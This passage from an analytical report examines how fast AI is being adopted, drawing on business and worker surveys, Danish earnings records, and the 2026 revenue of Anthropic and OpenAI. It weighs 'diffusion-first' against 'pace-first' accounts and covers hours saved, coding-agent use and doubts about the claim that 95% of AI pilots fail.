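The highest well-known figure comes from a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. According to Benaich, McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June and weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. Of the respondents, 36% worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

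Such organisations are a tiny fraction of all firms. They have dozens of departments, and a respondent can answer yes if any one of them uses AI. A respondent in one office may also know little about what the rest of the company is doing. The figure reasonably describes large organisations whose staff answer McKinsey's questions, but it would be a poor estimate for firms in general.

The rate is also now almost useless for measuring speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, about the same as McKinsey's rate for 2026. With so few organisations left to adopt AI, the rate can hardly rise, however quickly AI spreads within those that already use it.

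### Different levels, similar speed

The measures that still have room to grow give widely different levels of adoption but fairly similar speeds. The table applies the log-odds calculation to four of them. Ramp's starting point comes from its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

| Measure | Start | End | Log-odds growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, original wording | 3.7%, September 2023 | 9.6%, September 2025 | 0.51 |
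| BTOS, broader wording | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.50 |
| Ramp's customers | 44.8%, October 2025 | 56.8%, October 2026 | 0.48 |
| RPS, use for work | 35.1%, second quarter of 2025 | 45.2%, second quarter of 2026 | 0.42 |

On the log-odds scale, AI adoption is rising at almost the same rate among Ramp's customers as among other firms. In percentage points, it is rising faster among Ramp's customers, at 12 points a year compared with about 8, because they are near the middle of the S-curve, where it is steepest, and the average firm is not. One interpretation is that Ramp's customers are on the same path as other firms, about three years ahead.

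The four numbers could be close together by luck, and annual averages hide faster and slower months. The first row, for example, doesn't show the steepening that Poleg found in 2024. But the numbers come from a government survey with two different questions, a company's payment records and a survey of workers, and these sources are unlikely to have the same biases. Readers can therefore trust the pace of recent growth more than any of the levels.

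At a rate of 0.5 a year, adoption takes almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%. The diffusion-first account predicts this gradual growth for firms. Aschenbrenner's argument also allows for it, so the finding shifts the odds only a little towards the diffusion-first account. It is stronger evidence against the simple pace-first view, which doesn't include the lag.

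## Measuring how much work is done with generative AI

In the second quarter of 2026, workers in the United States used generative AI for about 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in late 2024. That quarter, 45.2% of workers used it for their jobs, so the average user must still have done most of their work without it.

### Hours assisted and hours saved

Bick, Blandin and Deming calculate the share of hours from the RPS in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report how many days they used it and for how long per day, choosing from ranges such as one to four hours. These answers give a lower and an upper limit on each worker's hours of use, and the paper reports the midpoint. The limits can be far apart. For someone who used a chatbot for one to four hours on each of five days, they are 5 and 20 hours,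 and the midpoint is 12.5.

The economists' companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, is based on asking the same people how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users are counted as saving no time. Savings rose from 1.41% of all working hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026.

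jsr6720, in *AI Across all disciplines*, a page of personal notes, quotes the St. Louis Fed's finding that users saved an average of 5.4% of their hours in November 2024. For that to equal 1.41% of everyone's hours, about 26% of workers must have used AI that week, assuming that users and non-users work equally long. The table uses this estimate and an average working week of 40 hours.

| Measure | Q4 2024 | Q2 2026 |
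|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | about 26% | 39.2% |
| Share of all working hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all working hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Assisted time per worker | 1.6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Time saved per worker | 34 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Assisted time per weekly user | 6.3 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Time saved per weekly user | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |

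Assisted hours, saved hours and the number of weekly users all grew by about half, so assisted and saved hours per user hardly changed. Bick and colleagues also found that weekly hours per user at work had been flat since November 2024, although private use had increased slightly.

The FRED Blog reads the same survey differently, concluding that existing users are using AI more. That could be true if newcomers use it less and lower the average. If everyone who used AI weekly in 2024 still did so in 2026, and newcomers averaged four hours a week, the earlier users would need to average about 7.6 hours, up from 6.3, to produce the overall figure. The published averages are not enough to confirm that earlier users' hours rose.

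Developers released much stronger models during those 18 months, and agents that carry out long tasks. Under the pace-first account, users should hand over more of their working hours with each generation of models, so the flat average is evidence against it. But the survey would miss some of the largest gains, because a worker who saved five hours a week in 2024 and fifteen in 2026 would answer "more than four" both times. According to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), 20.5% of weekly users and 33.5% of daily users were already saving four hours or more in November 2024.

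Large savings like these may make up most of the total. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% reported saving between one and eight hours, and 55% did not use AI regularly. The researchers recruited people online without random sampling, and a few respondents who greatly exaggerate could produce the same pattern. If the answers are roughly right, though, almost no workers save close to the average of 52 minutes, because most save nothing and a few save a full day.

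### Errors in self-reported time

People who report time saved must estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) point out in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that these estimates may be too high, and that experiments with other workers suggest this is common. For example, a marketer who asks a chatbot for ten slogans may count the time it would take to write ten, although without AI she would have stopped at three.

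When AI saves one person time, it can also create work for someone else. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can readily help. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Nobody subtracts this extra work from the time students save.

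Other errors make the figures too low. Workers may not notice AI inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption estimates as a lower bound. A survey of workers also misses tasks that AI completes without a worker. If a company's chatbot answers a customer's question, no customer service representative has used AI or saved time.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show how much more people produced. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of chatbot users put at least some of the saved time into other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. If American workers had turned all their saved time into equally valuable work, the increase from 1.41% to 2.17% would have added about half a percentage point a year to output per hour. The real addition could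 be smaller, since the work people fit into a spare half hour may be less valuable than their other work.

### Many occupations, few tasks with majority use

To learn whether AI helps a little with many kinds of work or a great deal with a few, which an average across the whole economy can't show, Bick and colleagues asked workers about specific tasks. Each worker typed in a job title and chose a matching occupation. The researchers then used O*NET, a government-sponsored database of occupations, to find the ten most important tasks in that occupation. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and AI users marked the ones they regularly used AI for.

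The economists then calculated two adoption rates. An occupation's rate is the share of its workers who use generative AI for their job. A task's rate is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it. They combined four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, covering nearly 14,000 workers. The rankings were fairly stable from one survey to the next, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise.

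More than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, and 40% had at least half. But fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half of workers using AI for them. The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The tasks with the highest rates were reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%). Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

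Whether AI use looks "shallow" depends partly on how finely the researchers divide work. Splitting "write a report" into research, drafting and checking would lower the rate for each part if different people used AI for different parts. Since fewer than half of workers used AI for their jobs at all, few tasks could have reached 50%. A low rate for a task therefore often means that many people doing it don't use AI, and doesn't show that those who do get little help from it.

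The study also compares where people use AI with where it could help. Researchers have produced "exposure scores" that rate how much AI could help with each occupation, given its abilities. The best of these scores explain about half of the differences in adoption between occupations, so capability matters, but they explain less than a tenth of the differences between individual workers.

The economists fitted a line relating exposure to actual use and compared each occupation with it. Some of the largest gaps are in office jobs.

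| Occupation | Use predicted from exposure | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 20.6% | 49.0% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and standardised procedures limit AI use in the clerical jobs, while workers with more freedom find uses that the scores did not cover. The diffusion-first account predicts this, although the study does not measure those barriers directly. Some of the rates may also be unreliable, because the study included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. The figure for laundry workers, for example, could change considerably with a larger sample.

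### What firms use AI for

The Census Bureau found limited use in firms too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* draws on about 117,000 responses to extra questions in the BTOS between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. More than half (52%) used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Firms seldom used AI in production, distribution or sourcing.

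Workers' use within firms was also narrow. In 65% of firms where workers used generative AI, they used it for no more than three types of task. Writing or editing was the most common, at 85% of these firms, compared with 50% for searching for information and 47% for analysing documents. However, a small firm may do only a few of these tasks, with or without AI. Since each firm counts once, these percentages mostly describe small businesses, and the results could be different for a company with thousands of employees.

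Among firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help workers with tasks, without replacing any tasks. Among firms that did replace tasks, 71% replaced only a small number. Employment cuts were rarer, at 2% of firms.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers about jobs with those from the Bureau's earlier set of questions.

| Effect of AI on the firm's total employment in the past six months | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
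|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are almost certainly percentages of firms that use AI. In the earlier survey, the increases and decreases add up to 5.4%, which matches the roughly 5% of AI-using firms in Bonney, Breaux and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*. Since 18% of all American firms use AI, job cuts at 2% of those firms would mean cuts at roughly 0.4% of all firms. The number of jobs cut is unknown, because a firm that cut one job counts the same as a firm that cut a thousand.

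Low rates of job cuts may not last if firms integrate AI more fully. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms using AI in more functions, or investing more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report employment decreases. Once the researchers accounted for those differences, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts. The study can't show that integration caused the cuts, since firms that planned to shrink may have invested in AI for that reason. But the finding suggests that the number of chatbot users is a poor predictor of AI's effects on jobs.

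### Use without the employer

The Census Bureau found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. So at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but didn't count as using it in a business function. The true share is higher, because some firms used AI in a business function without any of their workers using it for tasks.

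Danish workers also commonly used chatbots without their employer's help. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, provided its own chatbot or offered training. They then compared similar workers in the same occupations.

| What the employer did | Had ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% | 18% |
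| Encouraged use, provided a chatbot and offered training | 93% | 28% |

Workers who used chatbots without their employer's help were not necessarily breaking its rules. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, while 43% encouraged them and another 21% allowed them. Many workers in the first row may have had bosses who had not mentioned chatbots.

The differences between the rows are some of the best evidence for the diffusion-first claim that organisations affect the pace. Danish workers all had access to the same chatbots, but daily use was four times as high where employers did all three things. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations, so similar workplaces had chosen different policies. Firms may still have encouraged AI because their staff were already keen on it, in which case the policy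 caused less of the difference in use than the table suggests.

The same results weaken the idea that such barriers must take decades to remove. Encouragement costs an employer very little, and it was associated with nearly twice as many workers trying a chatbot. Training may help as well, and a firm can start a course much faster than a profession can change its licensing rules. In Lazer and colleagues' American survey, 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it.

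### What executives see and expect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States and three other countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, more than 90% of the executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

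These answers are consistent with American workers' reports of saving time. A firm whose staff saved 2.2% of their hours, and spent all the saved time on equally valuable work, would sell about 2.2% more per employee. A new competitor, a price rise or the loss of one customer could easily hide a change that small, and an executive would have no reason to credit AI for it. So the executives' answers are better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

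They expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Businesses' past expectations about jobs are a reason for caution. Around the start of 2024, about 5% of AI-using American firms reported that AI had changed their employment, and Bonney and colleagues found that the share expecting a change in the near future was close to 12%. Two years later, the share reporting a change was only 4.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because many firms had adopted AI in the meantime and may have had different plans. Still, firms predicted their own adoption fairly well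 but seem to have been much worse at predicting its effect on employment.

The executives also don't expect anything like the pace-first future. The extra 1.4% they expect over three years is less than half a percentage point a year. A believer in rapid progress could reply that managers who use AI for 1.5 hours a week are in a poor position to predict what the next models will do.

### Pay and hours in Danish records

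Danish data make it possible to check AI's effects without relying on anyone's opinion about them. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to government records of every respondent's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. They then compared how earnings had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if not. But the whole difference existed before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't have caused it. After the release, the earnings and recorded hours of the two groups moved together closely enough for the researchers to rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

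An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The March 2026 version is therefore slightly less precise about pay, but it has more detail on changes in work. Even where employers had done nothing, 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, and the share was about 18% where employers had taken active steps. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Another 26% was fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use.

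Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, particularly to IT support and office work. Those who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes, but they were too few to affect the average. People often change jobs because the new one pays better, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from AI.

The study's earnings data end in December 2024, so it offers little evidence about newer systems. Its method could also miss an effect that was the same for users and non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this in several ways. In one check, they compared their 11 occupations with the rest of the economy and found that those occupations' share of total hours and earnings had stayed at about 20%.

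The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but workplaces that had encouraged chatbots had not reduced their young staff any more than others had. The decline may therefore have another cause, or firms may have cut hiring in anticipation of AI before adopting it. AI may also have begun to affect these jobs after the Danish records end.

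### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Since the summer of 2025, business news has spread a much gloomier statistic from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People usually cite the report as showing that 95% of company AI pilots fail. It used interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

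The report found that about 60% of organisations had looked into custom or task-specific AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use. This means a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, which does not support the popular claim that 95% of pilots fail. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. The report also describes the 5% as a share of pilots, which contributed to the confusion.

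A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had brought a marked or lasting gain in productivity or profit, so a useful tool with no measured effect on profit could count as a failure. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. The sample is also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them.

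Other sources better support the observation that few companies can point to a financial gain. In a survey more than 100 times as large as that set of interviews, Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, also concludes from business surveys that most firms have not moved past pilot projects and only a minority have seen a measurable effect on profits. It lists poor data, disconnected IT systems and the difficulty of measuring results among the causes. Its author recommends reading those surveys with some skepticism.

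### A lasting limit or the start of a curve

In the RPS for the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted with about 16% of the average weekly user's working hours and saved about 5.5%. If these averages stayed the same, AI would assist with about 11% of all working hours if 70% of American workers used it weekly, and 16% if all of them did. Raising the share above 16% would require people to use AI more intensively, which the average user has not done so far.

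Shallow use could be a lasting limit for several reasons. The people with most to gain probably adopted AI first, so later users may find fewer tasks for it. Medical secretaries will still handle confidential records when models improve, which could restrict their use of AI. Much of the work that Bick and colleagues list, such as preparing treatment areas or driving, is physical.

The case for a rising curve depends on learning. In Bick and colleagues' data, experienced users used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. This could be because keen people started earlier, so the economists ran a second test. For each task a worker did, they predicted the worker's AI use in their other tasks from how often different people used AI for those tasks. When that predicted use was 10 points higher, the worker was 5.4 to 7 points more likely to use AI for the original task. Enthusiasm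 is a less likely explanation for this result, because the prediction is based on the tasks rather than the worker. It could still matter if enthusiasts choose jobs with tasks that suit AI, and the economists could control only for broad occupations.

Firms may need time to learn as well. In a pattern economists call the "productivity J-curve", a new technology brings little measurable benefit while firms spend time and money on training and reorganisation, then larger gains later. Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be in that early stage, because so much of the new work is integrating and checking AI. But a technology that never brought large gains would look the same in its first few years.

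Either reading fits the diffusion-first account. The lag that Aschenbrenner expected would also explain shallow use, so the flat hours per user are evidence mainly against the simple pace-first view.

Comparing new users with experienced ones would help to decide between the two readings. If people use generative AI more as they gain experience, those who started in 2024 should now average well over six hours a week, while newcomers pull the overall average down. If the limit is lasting, experienced users should also be close to six hours. The RPS already asks people whether they were using generative AI six months earlier, so its economists could publish average hours for each group.

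## Where use is deepening fastest

The average weekly user spent about as many working hours with generative AI in 2026 as in 2024. Yet Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in about twelve times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. Both can be true if most of the growth comes from a small group of heavy users, or from agents that work unattended for hours. Many of the heaviest users write software, and they are the strongest evidence against the view that use is slow and shallow.

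### Revenue at the two largest sellers

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter. The Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026) puts this at about 2.6 times the revenue of a year earlier, which implies roughly $3.8 billion then.

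| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion | about $5.2 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | $27 billion |

The last column is rough because Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. This affects the comparison between the two companies more than the measured growth of either one.

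The two companies' combined revenue grew about fivefold in a year. At that pace it would grow tenfold in about 17 months, which fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that the economic value of AI models would rise tenfold every year or two. Two companies' sales are only a proxy for that value, but their growth should still count somewhat in his favour. The diffusion-first account does not forecast revenue, but growth this fast fits it less well.

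Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to its models having compared poorly with competitors' for a time. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% that quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes a rebound from a period of slower growth. Some of Anthropic's slowdown may therefore have come from customers moving work to OpenAI, from which we can infer little about their total AI use.

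OpenAI's revenue growth then seems to have stalled. The company's annualised revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of September. It was about the same two months later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, Sacra estimates in *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. OpenAI's two flat months are weak evidence about the market as a whole, especially since the company is cutting prices.

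An apparent drop at OpenAI is even less informative. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. Axios reported that the higher number counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, so plotting the two numbers together would show a steep drop caused by the difference in accounting.

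### How much comes from businesses and from coding

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they accounted for 74% of the total. Almost no individuals spend that much on a chatbot, so the business share is probably at least three quarters.

Businesses and consumers each provide about half of OpenAI's revenue. 金融界 reports that business revenue doubled in a single quarter. If businesses brought in about $5 billion of the $10 billion, their revenue must have grown by about $2.5 billion, or three quarters of OpenAI's total increase. Consumers make up most of the people in the user counts but contributed much less of the growth.

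The share that comes from coding is harder to estimate. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest catalyst of the company's growth and says it had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026. That is about 13% of Anthropic's annualised first-quarter revenue. The true share for coding must be higher, because other companies also pay for Claude to use in the coding tools they sell.

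### Old customers with larger bills

Revenue can grow because more customers arrive or because existing ones spend more, and only the second counts as deepening use. Investors measure it with *net revenue retention*, which compares what a fixed group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago. Sacra puts Anthropic's at about 900%, which means that customers who together spent $100,000 in the earlier year would have spent about $900,000 a year later.

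If that figure covers all customers and roughly the same period as the twelvefold growth in revenue, then about three quarters (nine twelfths) of what Anthropic now earns comes from customers it already had. The exact share is uncertain because companies have some freedom in how they define the measure. A large firm's bill can also rise because it gives Claude to more of its staff, even if no individual uses it more. Even so, an increase this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms buy AI and then don't use it.

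Part of the rise may come from a change in how customers pay. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculates that a month of his own work with coding agents, which he did on two subscriptions costing $200 in total, would have cost $2,180 through the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests to a model and are billed by the token. He argues that business customers now pay those API prices. A customer with usage like his who moved from subscriptions to API prices would pay about eleven times as much for the same work.

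Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. We can't tell how much of the increase in bills came from the change in pricing without knowing that share for 2025. The same example shows that payments badly understate use among people who still have subscriptions.

### What falling prices do to the figures

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A firm that paid $1,300 for some work in one year could pay $100 for the same work in the next. Its spending would make it look as if it had nearly stopped using AI, even though its use had not changed. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to as much as 1,000-fold for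 some levels of performance.

A twelvefold rise in revenue and a 13-fold fall in prices would imply 156-fold growth in use only if customers had kept buying the same level of performance, and they didn't. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Some of the newer models are also more expensive. In November 2026 a token from Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much as one from Opus 5.5 and five times as much as one from Sonnet 5.5.

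Discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the company's published estimate, as Nolan reports. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, and quarterly growth about 52% instead of 47%. So the prices customers paid fell by around 3% in three months, whereas a 13-fold annual decline would mean a 47% fall over the same period.

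The 3% doesn't account for efficiency gains, since a newer model may need fewer tokens to finish a job. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Anthropic says in its investor prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Agents may use more tokens, because they may call a model dozens of times where a person would have asked one question.

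Chip supply provides a separate check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Use can grow faster than capacity when models become more efficient or when companies move chips from other work. Use therefore grew several times over, and probably faster than revenue, but the data don't support a single multiplier.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

The fastest measured growth is inside an AI company. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by what it would cost an outside customer at API prices. The doubling time describes only the most recent period, because the method lets the growth rate change at certain dates.

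OpenAI's own chart, which Willison (2026) describes, shows less smooth growth. The median researcher's use was almost nothing in February 2026, about $50 a day by April and $150 by June. Use then levelled off before jumping to roughly $600 by late August. That is a twelvefold increase from April to August, or an average of one doubling about every six weeks. Willison guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

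The figure is a median, so half of the researchers used at least that much, and a handful of enthusiasts can't explain it. But the researchers don't pay these prices, and their employer wants them to use the product. The figure therefore shows how much skilled people will use AI when cost, permission and access are hardly obstacles.

Few other workers come close. Rijo reports that Anthropic's business customers who don't write code spend less than $75 a month per user on average. At the other extreme, The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the developer Steinberger, who ran 100 agents at once.

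| User | AI use per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average non-coding user of Claude Enterprise | under $75 | Spending by the customer |
| Willison, by his own account a moderately heavy user | $2,180 | API prices; he paid $200 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, late August 2026 | about $12,600 | API prices, over 21 working days |
| Steinberger | $1.3 million | Bill for 100 agents |

By this measure, Steinberger's agents used as much AI as more than 17,000 ordinary office users combined. A survey of whether workers use AI and for how many hours would count him as one person with a normal working week. This is one way average hours per user can stay flat while spending multiplies.

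### One large rewrite

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in 2026. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code and took about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI agents. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

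This is much deeper use than asking a chatbot to polish an email. Agents did work that the company would probably not have attempted otherwise, because few managers will give a team two years to rebuild a program that already works. But the comparison relies on the engineer's own estimate, and GitHub sells AI coding tools. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and an agent can check its work by running both and comparing the results.

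Lines of code are a poor measure of what the customer gets. In the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, agents increased the volume of code far more than the number of releases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code changed as one of its research outputs, along with experiments and a model capability score. Experiments and capability scores are better evidence that agents speed up research, because a lab could produce a lot of code without learning anything.

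### How far firms hand over whole tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of studies that classify samples of Anthropic's traffic to show what customers ask for. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of business use through the API was what Anthropic calls automation, in which the customer hands over a task and takes the result with little discussion. In the Claude app, the share was about half. Computing and mathematical tasks alone made up 44% of API traffic.

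The 77% figure is high partly because it measures API use, where a company's software sends most requests and no one is there to revise a draft with the AI. The "whole task" may also be as small as sorting an email into the right folder. These figures predate the agents of 2026 and don't measure how long a task customers will now delegate. They do show that many firms had already built AI into automated processes when surveys of workers were still finding that people mostly used it for help with writing and searching.

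### Reasons to discount the fast cases

Anthropic has 11,900 heavy-spending customers and about 40 million smaller ones, so heavy spenders are only 0.03% of the total. Many of them are companies with thousands of employees, so the contrast is less extreme than it sounds. But AI is a small expense even for them. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that these payments were less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter.

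Spending appears to be broadening. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Sacra estimates their share at 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Customers outside the top five therefore increased their spending faster than the top five did.

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products, and some of the money spent on AI circulates within the industry. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this was *distillation*, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Heavy use by AI companies isn't evidence that AI is spreading into insurance or law. It matters more for the separate pace-first claim that AI research could speed up without wide adoption.

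Payments can also rise without anyone getting more done. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If the story is accurate, the mistake equaled about 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. With better settings, Steinberger's bill would have been about $300,000 instead of $1.3 million. The larger bill would look like four times as much use in the revenue data.

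The most serious doubt is whether software is representative of other work. Programmers work in text, on computers, with tools that an agent can operate directly. They can test the result in minutes and undo a mistake before any customer sees it, and they don't need a licence to let a machine write the first draft. A medical secretary has none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this evidence about coding and still expect change in medicine and law to be slow and take decades.

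### Software as the first case

A defender of the pace-first account can reply that software came first because AI companies know it best and can most easily check the results, and that other office work will follow. Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's prospectus, adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". This partly supports the reply, but Cowork started with a much larger customer base, so it could spread faster even if no user gave it much to do.

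One case outside software comes from the accounting firm PwC, which reported, according to Sacra, that it had cut an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. PwC sells services built on Claude, so it has an interest in reporting such results. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that doesn't show how deeply they use it.

Tests of the models suggest that the step from software to other work is substantial. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that leading models could reliably handle well-defined tasks from its own research work but failed at the more open-ended parts. In November it tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met its standard for employees. Much of programming can be turned into well-defined tasks with tests attached, but it is less clear how to do that for advising a client or managing a ward.

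Spending per non-coding user would be one of the best ways to settle the question. If software is the first case, their $75 a month should rise as programmers' spending did, perhaps about a year later. Claude Code reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue about a year after its release, so a similar figure for Cowork in early 2027 would be strong evidence that office work is following. But Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat app in September 2026 and may never publish that figure.

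Tracking the expenses of large firms would take longer but be more reliable. If Fortune 500 customers now spend just under 0.1% of their expenses on Anthropic and that share grew fivefold a year, it would reach about 2.5% after two years, too much to come from software departments alone in most companies. If the share levelled off at a few tenths of a percent while programmers' use kept rising, software would look like an exception. Researchers would still need to compare spending with results that a customer would notice, such as claims settled or contracts signed, and with how long each one took.

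## Testing whether better models speed up adoption

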